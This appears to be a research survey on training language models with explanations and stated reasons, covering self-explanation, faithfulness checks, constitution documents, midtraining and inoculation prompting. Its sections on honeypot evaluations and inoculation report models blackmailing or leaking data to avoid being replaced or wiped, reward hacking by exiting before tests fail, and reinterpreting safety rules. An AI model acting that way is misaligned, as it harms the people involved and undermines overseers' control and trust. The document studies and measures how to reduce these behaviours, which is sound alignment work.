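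Zhou and colleagues argue that a good training example should meet two conditions. The current model should be fairly likely to write it, and it should make the right answer more likely than the model's ordinary reasoning does. Expert solutions often fail the first condition. To compute 9!/8!, for example, an expert writes out both products and cancels them in one line. In its own explanation, the model defines a factorial, writes 9! as 9 × 8!, and then divides.

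They also prove that self-explanations meet the second condition on average. Suppose a model uses a good method in 10% of its attempts and a poor method in the rest, and that the good method gives the right answer 90% of the time and the poor one 10% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.09 + 0.09 = 18%. Each method produces half of the right answers, so keeping only the rationales that led to right answers leaves an equal share of each method. A model that used the methods in those proportions would be right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of the time. In general, if X is the probability that a rationale leads to the right answer, this selection changes the average from E[X] to E[X²]/E[X], which is never smaller.

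The proof assumes that a model follows Bayes' rule when it is given the answer, which is not guaranteed for a prompted language model. The condition also doesn't test whether the reasoning is sound, since a rationale that simply asserted the right answer would satisfy it. One published example is a problem about a card with one red side showing, where the task is to find the probability that the other side is also red. The model gets the calculation wrong in its ordinary attempt. The corresponding step of its self-explanation begins with the statement that the answer is based on the idea of conditional probability, which sounds more like a justification than a derivation.

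Even so, the explanations were useful for training. The table shows the percentage of test problems from the MATH collection that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved at least once in four attempts. The last row shows the result for the same model before this training, with 128 attempts per problem instead of four.

| Training | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
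| GRPO | 91 | 77 | 39 | 2 |
| GRPO and expert solutions | 95 | 83 | 65 | 12 |
| GRPO and self-explanations | 96 | 86 | 76 | 23 |
| None, 128 attempts | 97 | 80 | 42 | 9 |

The model trained on its own explanations solved more of the hardest problems in four attempts than the original model did in 128. This is some evidence that training did more than increase how often the model produced solutions it could already find. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the results show success on held-out problems without testing whether it extends out of distribution.

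Zhou and colleagues also tested self-explanations with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In seven of eight comparisons, models scored 7 to 11 percentage points higher with self-explanations than with expert solutions. In the eighth, a Llama model scored 50.2% on MATH with its own explanations and 53.6% with expert solutions, although the paper's caption describes the advantage of self-explanations as consistent.

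In their science experiments, Hübotter and colleagues also had a model learn from its own work, using its successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones. The largest gain was in chemistry, where the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 rose from 22.8% to 80.0%, compared with 57.5% for the better of two GRPO variants. Across these experiments, answers were up to 11 times shorter than with GRPO, so the model did not need to write long explanations to improve. However, this approach needs at least one successful attempt per question, while ExPO needs only the answer. Adhinarta and colleagues' doubts about self-distillation apply here too.

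### Explanations against misleading cues

Explanations determined which feature the odd-one-out agents relied on. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar effect in language models. For each of four classification tasks, they selected 1,000 training examples in which an irrelevant cue always accompanied one of the two labels. In a task on offensive social media posts, for instance, every offensive post might mention a username while no harmless post did. The test examples did not have this correlation.

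The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to give either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label. People wrote the explanations used in training, but the model had to write its own during the test. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The columns for training with a cue are averages over four cues: sentence length, present tense, a plural noun, and a statistical grouping of sentences that would be hard for a reader to notice.

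| Task | No cue, label only | No cue, explanation first | Cue, label only | Cue, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? (CREAK) | 84 | 85 | 69 | 79 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 92 | 89 | 71 | 84 |
| Which sentence makes more sense? (ComVE) | 97 | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| Is the post offensive? (SBIC) | 79 | 75 | 68 | 70 |

Explanations helped most in the tasks where the label-only model relied heavily on the cue. Without a cue, they slightly reduced accuracy in three of the four tasks, and the smallest GPT-3 model lost 13 points on average, perhaps because it wrote poor explanations. When Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue in e-SNLI, explanations improved accuracy only if the correlation between cue and label was above about 0.8.

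GPT-3 then wrote its own explanations to replace the human ones in its training data. It started from ten human examples and saw the correct label for each new example. On CREAK, training on these explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points over training on labels alone, compared with 10.0 for human explanations. On e-SNLI, the gains were 10.1 and 13.1 points. The gains were roughly four-fifths of those from human explanations, with hardly any human explanations needed.

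The explanations probably helped because they drew on GPT-3's general knowledge. GPT-3 wrote them before it trained on the skewed examples, and nothing in that knowledge suggests that a long sentence is more likely to be true. General knowledge would help less with Hwang and colleagues' robot arm, which always handled a large red cube, because a person might sensibly want either the large cube or the red one. A model's own explanations may help it ignore features that make no sense, but it cannot learn from them which of two reasonable features a person cares about.

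Some of the benefit didn't depend on what the explanations said. Ludan and colleagues shuffled the human explanations among examples with the same label, so that explanations were paired with examples they weren't written for. Across CREAK and e-SNLI, and averaged over three cues, the shuffled explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the correct ones. The researchers suspect that writing any explanation distracts the model from the cue, but they didn't test this.

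Other results are less favourable. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six smaller models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to produce human-written explanations along with their answers. They then tested the models on examples where cues that occur naturally in the data point to the wrong answer. In a well-known set of sentence pairs, for example, the word "nobody" often signals that the second sentence contradicts the first. Explanations tended to help when there was little training data, but with more data they often made the models more dependent on the cues. Larger models within a family benefited more.

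It is hard to say which difference between the two studies matters. Ludan and colleagues used larger models, only 1,000 training examples and artificial cues that were perfectly correlated with the label. Their models also wrote the explanation before the answer, so the answer could depend on it, whereas the models of Ross, Peters and Marasović wrote the explanation afterwards.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also trained models on data with strong misleading cues. Its method did better than training without explanations on all three datasets and at every dataset size. But the models received the correct reasons instead of having to come up with them.

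### Whether an explanation gives the real reason

An explanation is *faithful* if it states what caused the model's answer. Suppose a model labels a post offensive and explains that the post insults women, but would have labeled it harmless without the username in it. Even if the post does insult women, the explanation is not faithful, because it leaves out the username. We could discover this by deleting the username and running the model again, but not by reading the explanation more carefully.

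Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of check in research for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. It gives a model a set of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
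4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, and the agent concluded that the names of a function's parameters had misled Gemma. If so, Gemma should make the error less often when the parameters have different names, which the agent can check.

Each investigation produces measured results and a written explanation. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the results. They say the explanations are often compelling, but think many probably omit important details or are partly wrong.

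They first used the results to test whether tools that read a model's internal activity help explain its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Access to any of three such tools did not improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for complicated ones. For now, this result is a reason to test explanations by experiment where possible.

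The researchers also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, on the results. Each training question followed one of the model's own transcripts and asked whether a specific edit would change what the model had done. Both models became substantially better at predicting the effects of edits in new investigations, including some that used transcripts from a different source. They also improved on a standard test in which the prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The training data contained no hints, so this test was out of distribution.

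The training improved the models' ability to predict their behaviour, not the behaviour itself. The result doesn't show that the models had privileged access to their own reasons, because they could have learned which kinds of edit usually influence a language model, as an outside reader of the transcripts might. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and mixed results, so a model that can answer yes or no about one edit may still be unable to explain faithfully what it did.

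### Useful explanations and honest ones

An explanation does not have to be faithful to be useful for training. In ExPO, the model knows the answer before it writes the explanation, so the explanation can't be how it reached the answer. Training on such explanations still helped the model solve new problems. Likewise, the human explanations in Ludan and colleagues' experiments did not describe how GPT-3 worked, and the researchers say they used them only as a training signal. Ethical reasons that a model writes for its own training could also be useful without being faithful.

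A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful, either. A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 may accurately report that it "crossed out the sixes," but that explanation teaches the wrong method. For training, an explanation most needs to identify something that will still hold in new cases. Faithfulness becomes important when people use the explanation to judge whether to trust the model.

Rewarding explanations for looking good could make them worse for that second purpose. Suppose the model in the username example sometimes writes "offensive because it mentions a username" and sometimes "offensive because it is disrespectful". A judge who sees only the text will prefer the second explanation. Training on the judge's scores would make the first explanation rarer, but the model could still label posts by their usernames, and its developers would lose the clue that something was wrong.

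ExPO and STaR avoid this pressure because they do not score how the explanation looks, although their filters on answers let bad reasoning through. Comparing explanations with human ones, as Wang and colleagues did for critiques, gives the judge a better standard but still rewards agreement with people rather than an accurate report of the model's own reasons. Karvonen and colleagues propose instead that a good explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. By that standard, "because it mentions a username" is the better explanation, since it lets a reader correctly predict that deleting the username will change the label.

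## Training on the reasons behind values and rules

Companies that build language models now write long documents about how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. No document can cover every situation, so training on some cases has to produce good behaviour in others. Examples alone leave it unclear what a model has learned. A model that refuses to leak a company's files may have learned only that, or it may have learned not to harm people in pursuit of a goal. Several teams have tried to resolve this ambiguity by also training on the reasons for the behaviour, much as training the odd-one-out agents to predict explanations determined which of the confounded features they used.

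### Honeypot evaluations

Anthropic makes the strongest recent claim that reasons generalise better than examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company changed its training after Claude 4, its main model family in 2025, did badly on *honeypot evaluations*. These are fictional scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way of reaching it. In one, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept being wiped or threaten to expose him.

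The main score is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful action it is tempted to take, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. In all three, the model acts on its own, using tools.

Nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap is why it failed. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model relied on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

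### Refusing, and saying why

The researchers first trained on scenarios like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new honeypot scenarios, and a language model judge helped select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to take the misaligned action. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%.

They then changed how the assistant explained its refusals. While collecting responses, they added an instruction to the prompt, such as to operate transparently within society's rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training the model on its responses.

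The assistant refuses in both sets of transcripts, but its reasoning differs. In a published example without the instruction, it spends most of its answer on its own goals and rejects sabotage in one sentence. In an example with the instruction, it lists its obligations, notes that changing the data would falsify records, and plans to object through the proper channels. Training on the best set of this kind reduced misaligned actions to about 3%.

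| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, refusals only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, refusals with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related result for another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Training on synthetic records of tool use made the model leak information more often, and filtering the records did not meaningfully reduce the leaks. Training on a dataset can apparently produce bad behaviour, or fail to produce good behaviour, even when the actions in it are acceptable.

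### Advice to people in dilemmas

The most efficient dataset in the table consists of conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. It contains no honeypots. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, explains why people with knowledge of the grid should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

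Kutasov and colleagues produced the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, they generated scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it.
5. Claude answered, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

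Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misaligned actions from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, so advice without the rewrite was barely better than no additional training. This is surprising because the model that wrote the answers in step 5 had already been told to follow the constitution, and a similar instruction had been enough to make the honeypot data effective.

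The advice data also did better outside the honeypots, in Anthropic's held-out automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on test-like scenarios lowered the honeypot score but did not reduce misalignment in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on synthetic honeypots, followed the same pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

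### What else the rewriting changed

The experiment does not isolate how much of the difference between 15% and 3% comes from adding reasons. An instruction to be transparent and defer to people also changes the tone of an answer, the options it covers and what the assistant does instead of misbehaving. The final rewrite in the advice pipeline changes even more. Claude could have corrected bad advice, removed clichés or made the answer more thorough, and any of these might have helped. A cleaner test would vary only the reasons and keep the recommendation and writing quality the same.

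Anthropic also tested its own models, mostly with its own evaluations, and used Claude to write and revise the training data. The models in these experiments were pretrained before the honeypot scenarios were published, so they can't have read about the scenarios during pretraining. They may still have recognised an artificial situation as a test.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports small experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of the reason. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. With examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate was 94.5%. The rate was 97.4% when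 the model saw the boxed answers in training but the researchers excluded them from the training loss, so the model did not need direct practice at producing boxes.

However, a sentence that had nothing to do with boxes also helped. Starting each answer with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" raised the rate to 62.5%, about three-fifths of the gain from the relevant sentence. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%, and the researchers cannot explain why. The relevant sentence also states a general policy without giving a reason for it.

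Their experiment on animal welfare used real reasons. Another model wrote the training data, which was advice on food, pets and pest control that gave weight to animal suffering. A *stripped* version kept the same recommendations but replaced the ethical reasons with ordinary practical ones. Qwen3.5-4B expressed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts after training on the full version than after training on the stripped one. But a judge scored how much concern each answer expressed, and the stripped version had removed much of that expression from the training data. A model trained on the full version could therefore score higher by repeating the ethical reasons without giving better advice.

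### Documents about the constitution

Developers can put reasons in documents instead of conversations. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes articles, podcast transcripts, stories and other texts, and another model trains on them as if they were ordinary text. Anthropic used this method to teach Claude the constitution before training it on chats.

Kutasov and colleagues also turned the documents into questions and answers with the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the questions and answers. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents and mostly learn from chats how to use those facts.

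Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misalignment, although none were specifically about blackmail. The researchers used stories because a narrator can describe why a character acts as it does. One set of about 12,000 stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

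Training on a large set of constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models started from a base model and had only a small amount of generic chat training afterwards, so the figures are not comparable with the 22% and 3% in the table. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, over a hundred times as much text as the advice dataset.

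Models can learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. In these experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which is some evidence against pure memorisation. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think.

The benefit persisted when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a smaller model on harmlessness tasks, one without the constitution documents and three with them. Alignment also continued to improve. This was a favourable test, because the later training rewarded the same kind of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

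The researchers also improved generalisation without adding reasons. When they added more varied instructions and a list of tools that the model never needed to the harmlessness tasks, scores on the honeypots improved faster than with plain chats. More varied examples can therefore produce some of the improvement that the researchers attribute to principles.

### Two values from one set of cheeses

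*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly that documents can change what a model learns from examples. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about how the models should behave and why. They did this during *midtraining*, a stage between a model's original training on large amounts of text and its fine-tuning on conversations.

In their toy example, the fine-tuning conversations express cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could come from a liking for affordable things or for American things. Before this fine-tuning, one Llama model was trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to American values. Both were then fine-tuned on the same conversations.

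The first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Neither test involved cheese, so this was out-of-distribution generalisation. The conversations were identical for both models, so they could not have caused the difference. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed weaker effects.

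Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the published materials allowed, with six models. They point out that documents praising American values may simply make a model more pro-American, whatever it learns about cheese afterwards. To separate this from an effect on how the model interprets the cheese data, they calculated

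T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese),

where T is how strongly the model shows the value after each combination of training. Suppose a model picks the cheaper item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with cheese alone, 60% with documents alone and 65% with both. The result is 65 − 55 − 60 + 50 = 0. Each kind of training has helped, but the documents have not changed what the model learned from the cheese.

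Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The effect also varied within models. In Mistral-Nemo it was 0.20 for affordability and 0.01 for American values, while in Llama it was −0.04 for affordability and 0.16 for American values. So documents can determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but not reliably at this scale.

### Deliberative alignment and the agentic tests

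Li and colleagues also tested their method on scenarios in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations without tools or long email threads.

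Li and colleagues compared midtraining with a version of *deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024 to train a model to reason about a written specification before it answers. They used only the fine-tuning stage, in which the model trains on examples of such reasoning together with the answers, and omitted the full method's reinforcement learning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
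|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment, fine-tuning stage | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

(The figures are average rates of misaligned actions.)

Both approaches reduced misaligned actions in situations unlike the training conversations, and adding documents reduced them much further. The advantage of adding documents depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. With up to 80,000 examples, deliberative alignment alone brought Qwen3's rate of misaligned actions close to zero, as did the combination, so the test was too easy to show a difference between them.

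Baines and colleagues ran the released models themselves and confirmed the main figures. They measured a rate of 3.3% for Qwen2.5 after documents and fine-tuning, and 47.9% for deliberative alignment alone.

Li and colleagues tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more of them by writing three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, split them into many specific rules. The explanations and the extra rules both improved behaviour in the agentic scenarios.

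The explanations did help more with one type of error, in which the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, where the problem was rarer, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Giving the reason for a rule may make it harder for the model to twist the rule. But since more detailed rules also improved behaviour overall, part of the benefit of explanations may come from describing the desired behaviour in more detail.

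De la Fuente and Conmy found that the released Qwen3-32B models did worse than the original on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They attribute this to fine-tuning on reasoning written by a different model, Claude. Mixing ordinary questions with Qwen3's own answers into the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept misalignment low.

### When a few examples disagree

Some mistakes in real training data will contradict the developer's documents. Baines and colleagues tested how much contradiction the effect could withstand. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. Some clerks follow a charter, which ranks crews by criteria such as how few runs they have had this year, and others choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about one kind of clerk or the other, then on 8,192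 assignments in which the crew ranked first by the charter was also the cheapest.

After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, the largest model followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two rules disagreed. After training on documents about profit, it chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The documents had therefore separated two confounded motives. The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with cases that contradicted the documents. With this change, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew in 46%.

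In one respect a good learner should behave this way, because the 164 assignments were the only examples that distinguished between the motives, and all of them favored the same one. Moving the coin in the same share of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. But this sensitivity also means that a few errors in the fine-tuning data can outweigh a very large number of documents. Someone who talked to the model might not notice the change, because the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

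The documents gave more protection in the agentic scenarios. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. With 20% contradictory examples, the rate with the documents was 67%, the same as before any of this training. The original paper is inconsistent about the rate with no contradictory data. One chart, which appears to show a much more robust model, puts it at about 50%, but the paper reports 5% elsewhere. Baines and colleagues' measurements agree with the lower figure.

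Documents were also poor at teaching rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. In one experiment, the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing clerks applying them.

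These experiments test training on documents better than they test training on reasons. The charter's clauses are largely arbitrary, and the specification behind the documents made exact application the clerks' aim but hardly explained why the clauses existed. A model that understood the value of fairness still could not work out that the crew with the lower registry rank wins a tie. An ethical principle might extend further, because a model can apply it to cases that nobody listed.

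### Whether the effect survives later training

The evidence on persistence is mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), training on documents about well-behaved AIs reduced base models' misaligned choices on multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same collection of documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. One version was trained on 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs choose the good action, with their reasons for rejecting the alternative. A second was trained on documents in which AIs choose the bad action, and a third on neither set.

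After the usual training in mathematics and coding, the versions still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on. In more realistic chats, the two versions trained on documents mostly performed similarly to each other and as well as or better than the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. On some tests, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones.

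This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the benefits persist, but the two experiments used different documents and different later training. Anthropic went on to train its models to be harmless, whereas OpenAI's later training included no safety training. The documents' effects may last longer when later training supports them, although neither company has tested this directly with the other's materials.

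Even harmless training can weaken the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li and colleagues' released Qwen3-32B models and continued training them on ordinary questions unrelated to safety. At its worst point, the model trained with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement on the agentic scenarios, compared with 39% for the model also trained on the documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the documents made the behaviour more durable.

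Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence more than fine-tuning did. In a version of the shipping experiment, a model learned from rewards for correct assignments, without reasoning before it answered. Reading the charter documents made the model follow the charter only 8 percentage points more often, compared with 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

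### Inoculation prompting

A reason can also limit what a model learns from being rewarded for bad behaviour. Suppose the owner of the charging robot rewards it for parking across a doorway. The robot might learn that blocking doors is fine. If the owner first says, "Block the door tonight, I'm testing the alarm", the same reward is much weaker evidence that blocking doors is fine on other evenings.

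*Inoculation prompting*, which two research teams introduced in 2025, applies this idea to language models. Models often learn to *reward hack*, or collect the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can fail. Learning this can also make them worse in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight, which is known as *emergent misalignment*. To reduce this risk, developers add a line to the training prompt telling the model that the hack is acceptable in this case. They leave the line out when people use the model.

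Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that the model could pass only by hacking. They scored misalignment as an average of ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned. Models trained with inoculation hacked just as much, but had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. However, an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

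This is probably because the prompt already makes hacking the expected response, so training has less to change in the model's general behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tried the reverse by pairing highly aligned responses in the training data with an instruction to stop at nothing, and misalignment fell further. That prompt made good behaviour less likely, so the model had more to learn from each example.

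Jose and Stastny then tested whether documents could provide the same reason in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model came to endorse reward hacking and defended it in debates. Yet after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that learned to hack with neither the documents nor inoculation. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

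Another set of documents did work, this time claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model that was trained on them and then learned to hack made such judgements much more often, while either step alone had little effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a link between two ideas but do not easily break one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and being untrustworthy. That would also fit the cheese experiment, since a model has no strong prior associations with a taste for cream cheese. However, they tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and the two sets of documents differed in other ways besides whether the link was new.

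## Testing whether behaviour improves outside the training distribution

Suppose a developer trains an email assistant on 5,000 conversations in which it refuses to forward certain files. Each refusal comes with a reason, for example that the file would expose patients' medical records. The developer then claims that the reasons improved the assistant's behaviour in situations unlike those in training. A good test of that claim has six steps:

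1. Name the rival rules. If every refused file was marked "confidential", was going to an outsider and could have harmed someone, the assistant may have learned to react to any one of these.
2. Build cases where the rules disagree, such as medical records that nobody has marked, or a lunch menu that somebody has marked by mistake.
3. Remove the language. The test prompt should not contain the reasons or any instruction that produced them.
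4. Hold out speakers, reward functions and domains. The test needs requests from people who wrote none of the training data, companies with different rules about what staff may share, and settings other than email.
5. Increase the distance from the training data in steps, and report each step separately.
6. Repeat the whole training run several times in every condition.

### Finding out which rule the model learned

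A low score on cases where the rules give different answers shows that the model didn't learn the intended rule, but not what it learned instead. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) designed a test that shows both. They fine-tuned language models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". Qwen2.5-7B then solved 98% of puzzles of the same kind, but none when the instructions renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4.

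The model might have become unable to solve the puzzle, or it might have been ignoring the new names. To find out, the researchers built a "fake" version in which the instructions asked for numbers but the game accepted only the original words. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzle but had learned to ignore the instructions because they never changed during training. When the researchers used random names for the moves in each training example, success with numbered moves rose to 89%, and success in the fake version fell to zero.

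The email test can work the same way. If the assistant forwards the unmarked medical records and withholds the marked lunch menu, it is probably following the marks.

### Reading a principle and training on it

A model can often apply a principle in its prompt more flexibly than one it has only trained on. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, measured this difference in Gemini 1.5 Flash using invented facts, so the model could not already know the answers. In one experiment, the model learned about fictional celebrities from sentences that gave the name before the description, then had to name the celebrity from the description.

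With all the sentences in its prompt, the model got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning on them, it got almost none right, because it always chose names that had come after a description in training. The gap was smaller for simple comparisons of nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversed facts when they were part of a larger network of 110 categories, possibly because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. When the training data included only one fact about a category, having the text in the prompt hardly helped either.

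Having a model write out what followed from the training sentences, and adding those inferences to the data, closed much of the gap. Fine-tuning then often did better than reading in context. This suggests that a text should spell out the consequences of a principle as well as state it. However, the study used only one model, and nonsense words may have made reading in context harder.

The email assistant is worth testing both with and without the reasons in the prompt. If it behaves well only when the reasons are included, it can use the principle, but training has not made it do so unprompted. Song and colleagues' two-turn baseline had this problem on grid puzzles, where it lost most of its gain without the critic.

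### How far from the training data

An "out of distribution" input can be slightly or completely unfamiliar. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, gives the example of a network trained to recognise forks with three and five prongs. A four-pronged fork lies between these familiar cases. A six-pronged fork is outside the training range in one respect, and a two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is outside it in several.

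Lin and colleagues varied both the instructions and the difficulty of the puzzles. The table shows the percentage that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

| Training | As in training | Numbered moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Moves only, varied names | 91 | 89 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| Reasoning and moves | 100 | 80 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
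| Reasoning and moves, varied names | 100 | 98 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

Varying the names solved the problem with numbered moves but did not help with harder puzzles. Reasoning helped with two boxes, but it helped with the larger grid only when the names varied too. Testing only one kind of shift would therefore have been misleading. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each method's best stage of training by its average score on these same tests.

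### Controls for the added text

Adding reasons to training data changes several things at once. Each of these controls tests a different rival explanation for an improvement:

| Control | What the assistant trains on | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No text | the original examples, for as many training steps | More training would have helped anyway |
| Shuffled text | reasons taken from other conversations | Any ethical-sounding reason helps, whether or not it fits the case |
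| Irrelevant text of equal length | for example, remarks about the weather | The model benefits from longer answers or more text |
| Same actions without reasons | the same decisions, with the reasons removed | Whoever added the reasons also improved the decisions |
| Plain label | a tag such as "exposes private data" | The information helps, and the language adds nothing |

If the tag works as well as the reasons, the developer could have collected the same information with a drop-down menu. Even irrelevant text can help. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a filler sentence produced about three-fifths of the gain from a relevant one.

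Shuffled reasons can mislead the model, so matching reasons may do better partly because the shuffled ones do harm. Comparing both with the no-text control shows how much of the gap comes from that harm. *CritICL* (2026) used several similar controls for critiques in a model's prompt. Generic critiques, wrong answers without critiques, and critiques matched to the wrong type of failure all did worse than correctly matched critiques. Relevant examples of correct solutions helped, but much less than the full method.

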